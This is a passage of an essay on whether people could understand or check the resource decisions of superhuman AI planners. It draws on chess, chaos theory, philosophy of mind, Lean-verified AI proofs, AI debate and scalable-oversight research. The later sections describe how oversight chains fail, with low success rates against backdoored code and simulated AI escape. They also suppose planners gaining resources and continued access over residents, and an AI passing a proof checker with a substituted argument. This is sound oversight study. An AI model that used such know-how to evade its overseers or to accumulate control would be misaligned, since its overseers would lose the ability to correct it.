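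In chess, both players can see every piece, but in the region the planners would know the condition of each transformer and the residents would not, which favours the planners. Secrets could also work against the planners, because a mind cannot work out a fact for which it has no evidence, however long it thinks. One reader gave the example of the position of a country's nuclear submarines.

Chess also has only two sides, and whatever one gains the other loses. But billions of people don't act as a single player. The planners could offer one town cheap electricity in return for its support against another, and people could make similar bargains with one AI system against its rivals. Some of these bargains would leave everyone better off, so the planners might acquire resources without taking them from anybody. An engine that is a rook down has to start playing anyway, but a mind with few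 resources can cooperate, save and avoid conflict until it is no longer behind.

People may not get the practice that chess players get. Smerdon lost his first game to the chess engine Komodo before he found the right approach. In March 2026 Jeffery Xiong became the only player to win a blitz challenge in which another engine, Leela, gave up its queen for a knight. He finished 20–14 ahead after losing on his first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Residents who signed away their power supply might have no second chance to apply what they had learned.

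Some of these differences help the residents and others hurt them, and nobody has measured their sizes, so the Elo figures are no basis for estimating how much of the grid the residents would keep. Chess does show that a material lead can offset an enormous difference in ability, and that the lead needed depends on the time available and how complicated the contest becomes.

### Limits on what any mind can predict

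More intelligence brings no advantage in noughts and crosses, because an ordinary adult can already play it perfectly. It may also bring little advantage when a task is too hard for any mind. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that many important predictions are this hard because they concern chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, do worse than a guess from historical averages after about ten days.

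The arithmetic is unfavourable even to a brilliant forecaster. If the initial error is e and doubles every d days, the forecast remains useful until the error reaches some limit E, which happens after

d × log₂(E/e) days.

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements that are 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days, and measurements that are a million times more precise extend it by 40. Heninger and Johnson add that some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable, so precision cannot improve indefinitely. They think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

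Barak and Edelman extend the argument to running companies and countries. They argue that the further ahead a leader plans, the less a superior mind gains over simple rules of thumb. They cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and the chief executives of large companies only about 0.85. If raw intelligence decided long-term success, companies would presumably choose cleverer executives. This is weak evidence about posthuman minds, because boards look for many qualities besides intelligence, and differences among Swedish men are a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range.

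Barak and Edelman do expect AI systems to surpass people at work with a shorter horizon, such as engineering. Much of a contest over resources consists of such work, and there a slight advantage can be enough if it recurs. Suppose the planners have a 51% chance of getting the better deal in each contract they negotiate. Over 10,000 independent contracts, they have about a 98% chance of getting the better deal in most of them. Even if chaos rules out a thirty-year master plan, the planners' share of resources could still grow steadily.

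A mind can also influence a system it cannot predict. One reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out that people already cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. The planners could not forecast the wind three weeks ahead, but they could build enough storage to keep the lights on whether or not it blew. Manipulation need not depend on exact prediction either, since ordinary con artists deceive people without it.

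Other readers noted that steering requires continued access. A chaotic system soon drifts off the desired path unless somebody keeps correcting it, and a less intelligent party who can respond more often may be able to undo a clever intervention. If the residents controlled the switches and the planners could act on the grid only once a year, the residents could correct most of what the planners did. But if the residents hired the planners to run the grid, they would give them continued access, and the planners would adjust it every second.

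## Could people understand the decisions?

Residents who wanted to correct the grid planners would first need to know why the planners had given 700 megawatts to the data centres and only 300 to the homes. According to the second premise, people could not understand such decisions if posthuman minds made them. Some philosophers think there are ideas no human brain can form, while others think people can understand anything given enough time.

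### Ideas that people might be unable to form

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the rise of humankind and called it "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once been able to set stories about unknowable powers millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. Faster thought alone would have troubled him less. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years, and he expected the difference between people and the strongest superhuman minds to be as profound as that between dogs and people.

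Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would follow. Five years later, in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he claimed only that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying big changes would come. Vinge's claim is also compatible with residents understanding much of the grid plan.

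Bostrom similarly wrote in his essay *Transhumanist Values* that chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophies or the complexities of human society, and that people may likewise be unable to form a realistic idea of posthuman life. A chimpanzee in a zoo can notice that its house has become colder, but it cannot find out that the city council has cut the heating budget, because it has no concept of a budget or a council.

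The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this kind of limit in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead to a grasp of it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot. Something closed to a mind need not be mysterious in itself. For example, no monkey can think about electrons, although they are ordinary parts of nature.

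McGinn thought people were closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. They form concepts of the brain by observing objects in space and concepts of consciousness by attending to their own experience, and he argued that neither method can reveal how the two are linked. Residents would be closed to the planners' reasons for the grid plan only if those reasons depended on a concept that residents could not reach by observation, introspection or theory. Forecasts of migration and the condition of transformers do not seem to require such a concept, but the planners might organise these facts in a way that nobody has thought of.

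Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey that cannot understand electrons is not puzzled by them, because it cannot understand questions about them either. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, just as residents can ask why the homes received only 300 megawatts. People do differ from monkeys in this way, but they may still be unable to understand the answers to the questions they ask. There may also be questions that the planners consider important but that no resident could ask.

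Nobody can prove that some concepts are beyond human understanding by giving an example, because explaining the concept would require understanding it. The evidence for such limits is therefore indirect. Every other animal has them, and the human brain is also a finite organ that evolved for purposes other than understanding every possible concept.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects such limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that any being can. His argument from the universality of computation is roughly as follows.

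1. A universal computer can imitate any physical process as closely as one likes, including the thinking of a posthuman mind.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a universal computer can.
3. A person can therefore work through any train of thought that a posthuman mind can have.
4. The only remaining differences are speed and memory, and people can use machines to make up for both.

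The first step is a principle of physics that Deutsch proposed in 1985, and the second is the point about Turing's clerk. The difficulty comes after these two steps, because working through a train of thought may not be the same as understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. He follows the rules and gives perfect answers to questions in Chinese, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A clerk who worked through the planners' program by hand would likewise produce the plan without knowing why it was a good one. Some of Searle's critics replied that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the clerk, who is the one with a vote, still does not understand the plan.

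Deutsch also argued that people create explanations by making guesses and criticising them, and that this process can reach any explanation. He compared it to an alphabet, which can spell words that nobody has invented yet, whereas a script with one picture for each word needs a new picture for each new word. He believed human thought had made a similar jump from a limited range to an unlimited one, and that saying some things make sense only to other minds was an appeal to the supernatural.

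Deutsch's claim that people could come up with any explanation is a conjecture, and the universality of computation does not prove it. Anyone can see how an alphabet's letters combine to spell any word, but nobody can yet say in comparable detail how people come up with new explanations, as Deutsch acknowledged.

An explanation can be far shorter than the process it explains. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, and nobody can track them all, but a child can learn why a kettle takes a few minutes to boil. Similarly, AI planners might carry out 10^15 operations a second and still have a reason that fits in one sentence, such as "The substation will be at its limit until 2029."

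But some things have no short explanation. Suppose each grid plan is a string of n binary digits. There are 2^n such strings, but fewer than 2^(n−10) strings that are more than ten digits shorter, so no language can shorten the description of even one plan in a thousand by more than ten digits. Most of these plans are nonsense, and a sensible plan has more pattern. Even a perfect decision, though, can lack a pattern that people can see. Computers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Strong players who replay such endings can make little sense of long stretches of them. They know each move wins, but they cannot give a reason that would help them find the next one.

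### An explanation that takes 10,000 years to read

Suppose a full explanation of the grid plan exists in plain English but takes 10,000 years to read. At the reading pace assumed earlier, it would be about 420 billion words long, and the 30,000 hypothetical AI agents would write it in just over three days. By Deutsch's standard, people can understand the plan. But this explanation is no more useful to a resident who must vote within four years than one that used concepts she could never form. The second premise could therefore be true of voters even if Deutsch is right about people in general.

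A million residents could divide the explanation among themselves and read it all in under four days, but each would know only one part. They could then summarise it in four rounds, each cutting the text to a hundredth of its length. The final summary would be 4,200 words long, and a councillor could read it in about 18 minutes. It would contain one word for every hundred million in the original, and the residents who wrote the summaries would have decided what to leave out.

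Large organisations already work like this. In the discussion with Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan observed that no one person was said to understand a Boeing 747 fully. He concluded that companies were already superhuman in what they could produce, since a chief executive's decision draws on far more thinking than one person could do. An airliner shows that people can rely on a shared understanding that none of them has alone. But engineers divided the aircraft into parts that one team could understand, and they agreed how the parts should fit together. The planners would not need to divide their reasoning that way unless somebody required it.

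Reasoning that does not divide into parts also strains human memory. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. The value of one cable in the grid might depend on the weather, the price of gas, the state of ten other cables and the number of families moving in, all at once.

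People can write all these facts down, but a reader cannot keep them all in mind at once. Experts partly get around this limit by combining several facts into one concept, such as "peak demand" in engineering. This works only if the details it hides do not matter to the decision. If the planners' advantage over the residents came from those details, an explanation simple enough for the residents to follow would leave out the reasons the plan was better than one they could have written.

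### Understanding minds that do not exist yet

Roden took a position between Vinge's and Deutsch's. He argued that people have no grounds for declaring posthumans impossible to understand in principle, but may be unable to understand them before they exist.

The first claim rests on his view that there is no human essence, meaning no set of properties that every human must have. He reasoned that if there were things no human could ever understand, that inability would be part of the human essence. Without an essence, there is no fixed list of such things. People fail to understand many things that they might understand in better conditions, and posthuman thought could be one of them.

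This is less reassuring for the residents than it sounds, because a limit can be real without being part of anyone's essence. Human muscles are too weak to lift a lorry, however we define "human". Roden himself accepted that everyone "not altered to an equivalent degree" might be unable to understand posthuman thinking, and that includes unaugmented humans. He suggested that some beings might think in both human and posthuman ways and act as go-betweens. But these go-betweens would be altered too, and the residents would have to take their word for what the planners meant.

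Roden based the claim about timing on diachronic emergence, the idea that some results of a process cannot be inferred from its starting point and can only be discovered by letting it run. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal languages for logic, which programmers later used as the basis for the grammar of computer languages. Roden thought no forecaster of the time could have predicted what would come of such abstract work. He expected the same difficulty with posthumans, because many different technologies might produce them and nobody can be sure that a technology is feasible without a working prototype.

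Once people have seen such a result, they can predict that similar causes will produce it again. Roden imagined "Posthuman Studies" becoming a real field of research after the first posthumans appeared. The region's council could therefore learn about a new planner by running it on a small part of the grid for a few years before giving it the rest. This would help less if developers replaced the planner every six months with one that thought differently, because researchers would always be studying a system no longer in use.

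### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A person who cannot follow a mind's reasoning may still predict the outcome. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. As a mind becomes more capable, an observer becomes less able to predict its individual actions but more confident that it will achieve its aims.

A chess beginner can safely predict that Stockfish will beat the strongest human player, but not which moves it will make. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as Stockfish by making them. Even an expert who guessed each move correctly half the time would have about one chance in a trillion of getting 40 in a row.

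The beginner's prediction about who will win depends on knowing that Stockfish is much stronger and that it is trying to win. The residents might be sure that the planners were more capable, but they could not look up the planners' goals in a rulebook. If the planners wanted a cheap and reliable supply for everyone, the residents could expect to get one, and could expect any changes they made to worsen it. If the planners wanted something else, their ability would make that other outcome more likely. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee success, since Stockfish often loses when it starts without its queen.

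Hal Finney, a programmer, used insects to argue that simple predictions can be very useful. A butterfly avoids large moving animals, which protects it from people even though it understands nothing about them. Lice and cockroaches have done well living among people with an equally simple view of the world. Finney concluded that people might predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that their own concepts can describe, without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it.

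The comparison is less encouraging for resources. A butterfly can escape a net, but it cannot foresee that a farmer will plough the meadow next spring because the price of wheat has risen. Decisions about land have probably harmed insects more than nets ever did. Insects also acquired their useful responses through the deaths of countless others that responded differently, and people would not want to learn about the planners that way.

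The residents could still learn a good deal about how the 1,000 megawatts were divided. They could add up the shares, read the meters, and ask the planners to repeat the work with one fact changed. If the planners answered that 5,000 more families would raise the homes' share to 320 megawatts, the residents would know one thing that would change the decision, though not the reasons for it. They could not check every case this way, because even 40 facts that could each be true or false have about a trillion combinations.

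Part of the decision would not be technical. The planners might report that each extra 100 megawatts for homes would raise the average bill by 3% and eliminate 200 jobs in the region. Residents could understand that choice without being able to derive the figures, and they are used to making such choices on engineers' advice. But they would not know whether the figures were right or whether the planners had left out a better option.

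### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The chess engine AlphaZero taught itself to play without seeing a human game. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its neural network. A mind with a very different history may therefore arrive at some of the same ideas as people. Researchers have also tried to teach people chess ideas that only a machine had.

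The overlap may be smaller in a program's most advanced processing. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its network processes a position in a series of layers. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or hold familiar ideas in a form that the test could not detect.

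Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero had and people did not. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights, v, that gives each position a score for how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero also looks ahead before it moves, and this search shows which line of play it preferred and which it rejected. For a concept that AlphaZero was trying to bring about, the score had to satisfy

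v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) is the list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) is the list at the same point in a rejected line. For something that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size. This tends to set most of the weights to zero and remove whatever is irrelevant to the concept.

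The candidates included familiar ideas and oddities that applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the full version on a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested whether it then did better on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the remaining concepts with patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and removed the 27.1% of them that did not look new. Fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates passed both stages.

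Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, and first tried puzzles based on them. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no explanation of the underlying ideas, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

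| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the experiment was small. The grandmasters did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues found the average gain statistically significant. A cruder check leaves more doubt, because if teaching had no effect and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games would have helped test these possibilities.

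One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen, and later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn's advance had not exposed Black's king. People can understand AlphaZero's decision because they can give the reason for it and say what would change it.

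Schut and colleagues understood the concept as a whole far less well. They could not say exactly what its puzzles had in common or why AlphaZero should treat them as a single idea. The grandmasters may have learned to use something that nobody can put into words. A council in that position could perhaps recognise a good grid plan but could not explain it to voters.

The experiment cannot show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, warns that people may not be able to learn an idea that one AI can learn from another. The 97.6% that the researchers discarded doesn't measure what people can't learn either, because so many of the candidates were familiar or useless. The result is evidence that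 people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, at least when the system is superhuman only at chess. However, the pupils were among the best chess players in the world, and most residents will never have comparable expertise in grid engineering.

### Keeping people who can follow the reasoning

If only experts can follow a powerful system's ideas, everyone else depends on there being enough of them. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues that the United States is letting its supply of mathematicians shrink just as AI systems begin to make mathematical discoveries. He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year and that Harvard cut its intake by more than half. He compares mathematicians to the engineers at an automated water plant, who seem unnecessary until the plant fails in a way its designers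 did not expect.

Park's main example is a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had used methods from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements that exceed the upper limit Erdős had conjectured. Nine mathematicians had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument to put it into terms their colleagues could use. Their paper, published on the day of the announcement, also confirmed the argument. Park concludes that understanding is a capacity rather than a product like a proof, and that it disappears if nobody trains the people who have it.

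The example also suggests how quickly experts might fall behind. If nine specialists needed a month for each result of this kind, a system that produced a thousand a year would keep 750 specialists busy full-time. The nine could follow this proof because it used mathematics that people had already developed. A posthuman mind might use mathematics of its own, which specialists would have to learn first.

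Some people would reply that countries need not pay for experts now, because AI tutors could train new ones whenever they were needed. Park answers that nobody would attempt heart surgery after watching videos of it. That is a good objection to relying on recorded lectures, but it is weaker against tutors that can set exercises and correct mistakes. Training would still take years, and a region that discovered a fault in its grid plan could not wait that long.

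Chess suggests that people may keep up a skill after machines surpass them at it. The highest rating a human has reached dates from 2014, 17 years after a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match. But chess players can earn a living because audiences enjoy watching people play. Engineers who read grid plans would attract few paying spectators, so the region would probably have to pay them itself to keep up the skill, including in years when the planners made no mistakes.

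Park thinks mathematicians could notice when a proof is incomplete or when a system has answered the wrong question, even if they could never match a superintelligence. He also wants AI systems to state the claims that important decisions depend on in a form a computer can check. People would then need to know enough mathematics to understand what the computer had checked.

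## Could people check decisions they do not understand?

Someone who cannot solve a difficult sudoku can still check a finished one by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. This takes a few minutes, no matter who or what solved the puzzle. The third premise is that unaugmented humans could not check the decisions of posthuman minds. If resource allocation were like sudoku, that premise would be false however large the cognitive gap became.

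Checking also stays manageable as puzzles grow. In a sudoku with 100 rows, a checker looks at 300 groups of 100 squares, or 30,000 entries, although there are far more ways to fill the grid than any computer could try. Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can confirm a "yes" given the right evidence, such as a completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can find that evidence for every problem in NP, but nobody has published an accepted proof.

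A claim that a puzzle has no solution is much harder to check, because there is no completed grid to look at. The region's planners made this kind of claim when they warned the council that any other plan would cause blackouts. The councillors could test the planners' own plan against a list of requirements, much as they would check a completed sudoku, but to confirm the warning they would have to rule out every other plan.

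### Proofs that a computer can check

Park proposes that AI systems should state important claims in a form a computer can check. This already works in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Because the kernel is short, experts can examine it closely or write their own version. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept a proof without trusting the author or following the argument.

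On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

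One of these was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are too hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the text so unclear that she compared its author to someone on psychedelics. She had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs, but Aaronson was still fairly sure that this one was right because it had a Lean certificate.

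People still had to read the results that had no certificate, and many of the manuscripts were hard to read. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, reports that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

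Some of the results were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the remaining results to be right or fixable, but he told *Scientific American* that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

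AI systems can now write formal proofs quickly. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve an earlier problem and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, which added about a fifth to the time. Reading everything the 30,000 imaginary agents wrote would take over a million people, but a kernel could check any part written as a formal proof. The residents could refuse to consider a claim about the grid until the planners supplied a proof.

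### Whether the theorem is the right one

A valid proof can leave people with a false belief about what it establishes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The factorisation fails at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the argument the researchers had written was still wrong.

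They found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time. At one point the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. At another point, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues claimed only that the Lean code did not verify the written proof, not that the proof was wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

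This can happen without any intent to mislead. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the code, an AI system that finds a gap in the written argument can pass by using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in translating mathematical texts. That result concerns all possible texts, so careful readers may still be able to compare a particular text with its code. But the residents could receive a certificate that establishes a fact about the grid plan along with an explanation that is wrong, and they might believe they understood the plan when they had only checked it.

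A formal theorem can also be weaker than the claim people want to check. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a sound mathematical foundation. Five physicists compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

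*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), by five physicists including Douglas and Gross, explains that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid. The hard part was deciding whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

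Some people still disputed what it had achieved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the official statement of the problem does not accept this weak kind of existence proof without further results. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that statement with Edward Witten, was one of the five physicists on the committee. A second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that OpenAI described related material as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although the material lacks the Higgs field that the model needs. Running Lean again could not settle either objection, because both are about what the theorems mean.

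On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs, both with Lean code, of a conjecture that is easier to state. It dates from 1979 and is about mathematical expressions that are easy to define but cannot be computed efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, though nobody had publicly documented a full review by human mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Using several checkers protects against a mistake in one of them but not against a badly worded theorem. That risk is smaller when specialists have been discussing the conjecture for 47 years.

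A theorem about the region's grid would not have that history. Suppose the planners prove that no connected home will lose power for more than an hour a year. Even if the proof is perfect, the planners could keep their promise by refusing to connect new homes. The residents would need someone to check the statement for omissions, as a lawyer would check a contract. That is much less work than reading the proof, but it includes reading all the definitions the statement depends on, and those of terms such as "connected" and "lose power" may be long.

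### Two systems and a weaker judge

Logic alone cannot prove most claims about a grid plan, such as the claim that 5,000 families will move to the region. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to check such claims. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that lies would be easier to refute than to defend.

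Debate would help the council test the planners' warning that every other plan would cause blackouts. A rival system could refute the warning by producing one plan that works. The planners might reply that this plan fails in a cold week without wind, and the rival might answer that stored power would cover that week. The council would then only have to check whether the stored power was enough. If a rival as capable as the planners searched hard and found no workable alternative, that would be some evidence for the warning.

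Irving and his co-authors showed that, in theory, debate can greatly extend what a judge can check. A judge limited to polynomial time who hears from one adviser can settle questions in NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

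A typical PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. If a game lasts 40 moves and each player always has 30 options, there are about 10^59 ways to play it, far too many to examine. In a debate, one system plays for the claim that the first player can force a win, and the other plays against it. If both play perfectly, the first system wins exactly when the claim is true. The judge watches this single game and needs to know only the rules and who won.

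The same paper included a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels. This is encouraging, but reading digits is far simpler than judging a grid plan. The theoretical result also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and perfect play by the debaters, which may take more computing power than any system has.

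Later experiments with human debaters revealed another problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 1,000 steps, and one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the mistake. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because some are correct.

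In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.

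The estimator therefore does not need to know where the mistake is. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the estimator has not accepted the conclusion. If the prover also does not know which step is wrong, it cannot easily show that any particular estimate is bad.

The method assumes that arguments for true claims have a property its inventors call stability. In a stable argument, small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the planners say that the region's storage sites will cover a cold week, and that any 15 of the 20 sites would be enough. The plan succeeds about 99.97% of the time if each site has a 95% chance of working, and about 98.9% of the time if each has a 90% chance, so the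 argument is stable. If all 20 sites had to work, the same change would reduce the chance of success from 36% to 12%.

Nobody knows how many true and important claims have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof in which every step is necessary seems unstable, though a formal checker can verify it instead. Prover-estimator debate also assumes that the honest system has about as much computing power as its opponent, and that people judge the simplest claims correctly.

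### How often weaker overseers succeed

Computer scientists use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how well such supervision works. AI systems played games in which one side, the Guard, tried to prevent something and the other, the Houdini, tried to get it past the Guard. Each system has a general Elo rating, plus separate Guard and Houdini ratings for each game.

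Their model relates a system's rating at a game to its general rating. Below some level of general ability, a system cannot play the game at all, as a toddler cannot play chess. Above that level, its rating at the game rises in a straight line until further ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses. The researchers found this pattern when AI systems wrote programs to play a simple counting game, and then applied the model to four games that resemble oversight.

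They used the results to study nested oversight. A trusted system checks one that is slightly more capable. If the check succeeds, the newly checked system becomes trusted and checks the next, and so on until the chain reaches the system that people most want to check. For a target with a general rating 400 points above the first Guard, they calculated these chances of success:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
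|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The Elo formula uses the two ratings for the game to give the Guard's chance of success at each step. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of these chances. More steps make each comparison less one-sided, but each added step is another chance to fail.

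Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to both roles. If the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time, while longer chains do worse than a chain of two. If the target is 800 points more capable, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, and even the best chain, which has four steps, succeeds 33% of the time. A larger gap requires more or harder steps, so the chain's chance of success falls as the target gets stronger.

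We can't predict from these figures how well residents could oversee grid planners. The hidden faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. More capable systems produced more faults that worked, but were no better at hiding them from the Guard. In the wargame, systems only described how they would try to escape, and the debate results depend on the assumption that the two debaters would really compete. The chances of success are still very low for anything that people rely on. By comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year.

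Debate may also work less well when the judge lacks ability, not just information. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that most of debate's successes came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. They tested AI judges on expert-level questions, with consultants more capable than the judge. Ordinary debate led the judge to the right answer only 49.2% of the time. When the consultants looked together for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer, the judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%.

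The improvement is real, but much of the work moved from the judge to the consultants. In their analysis, the judge's accuracy is roughly

P(both consultants end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

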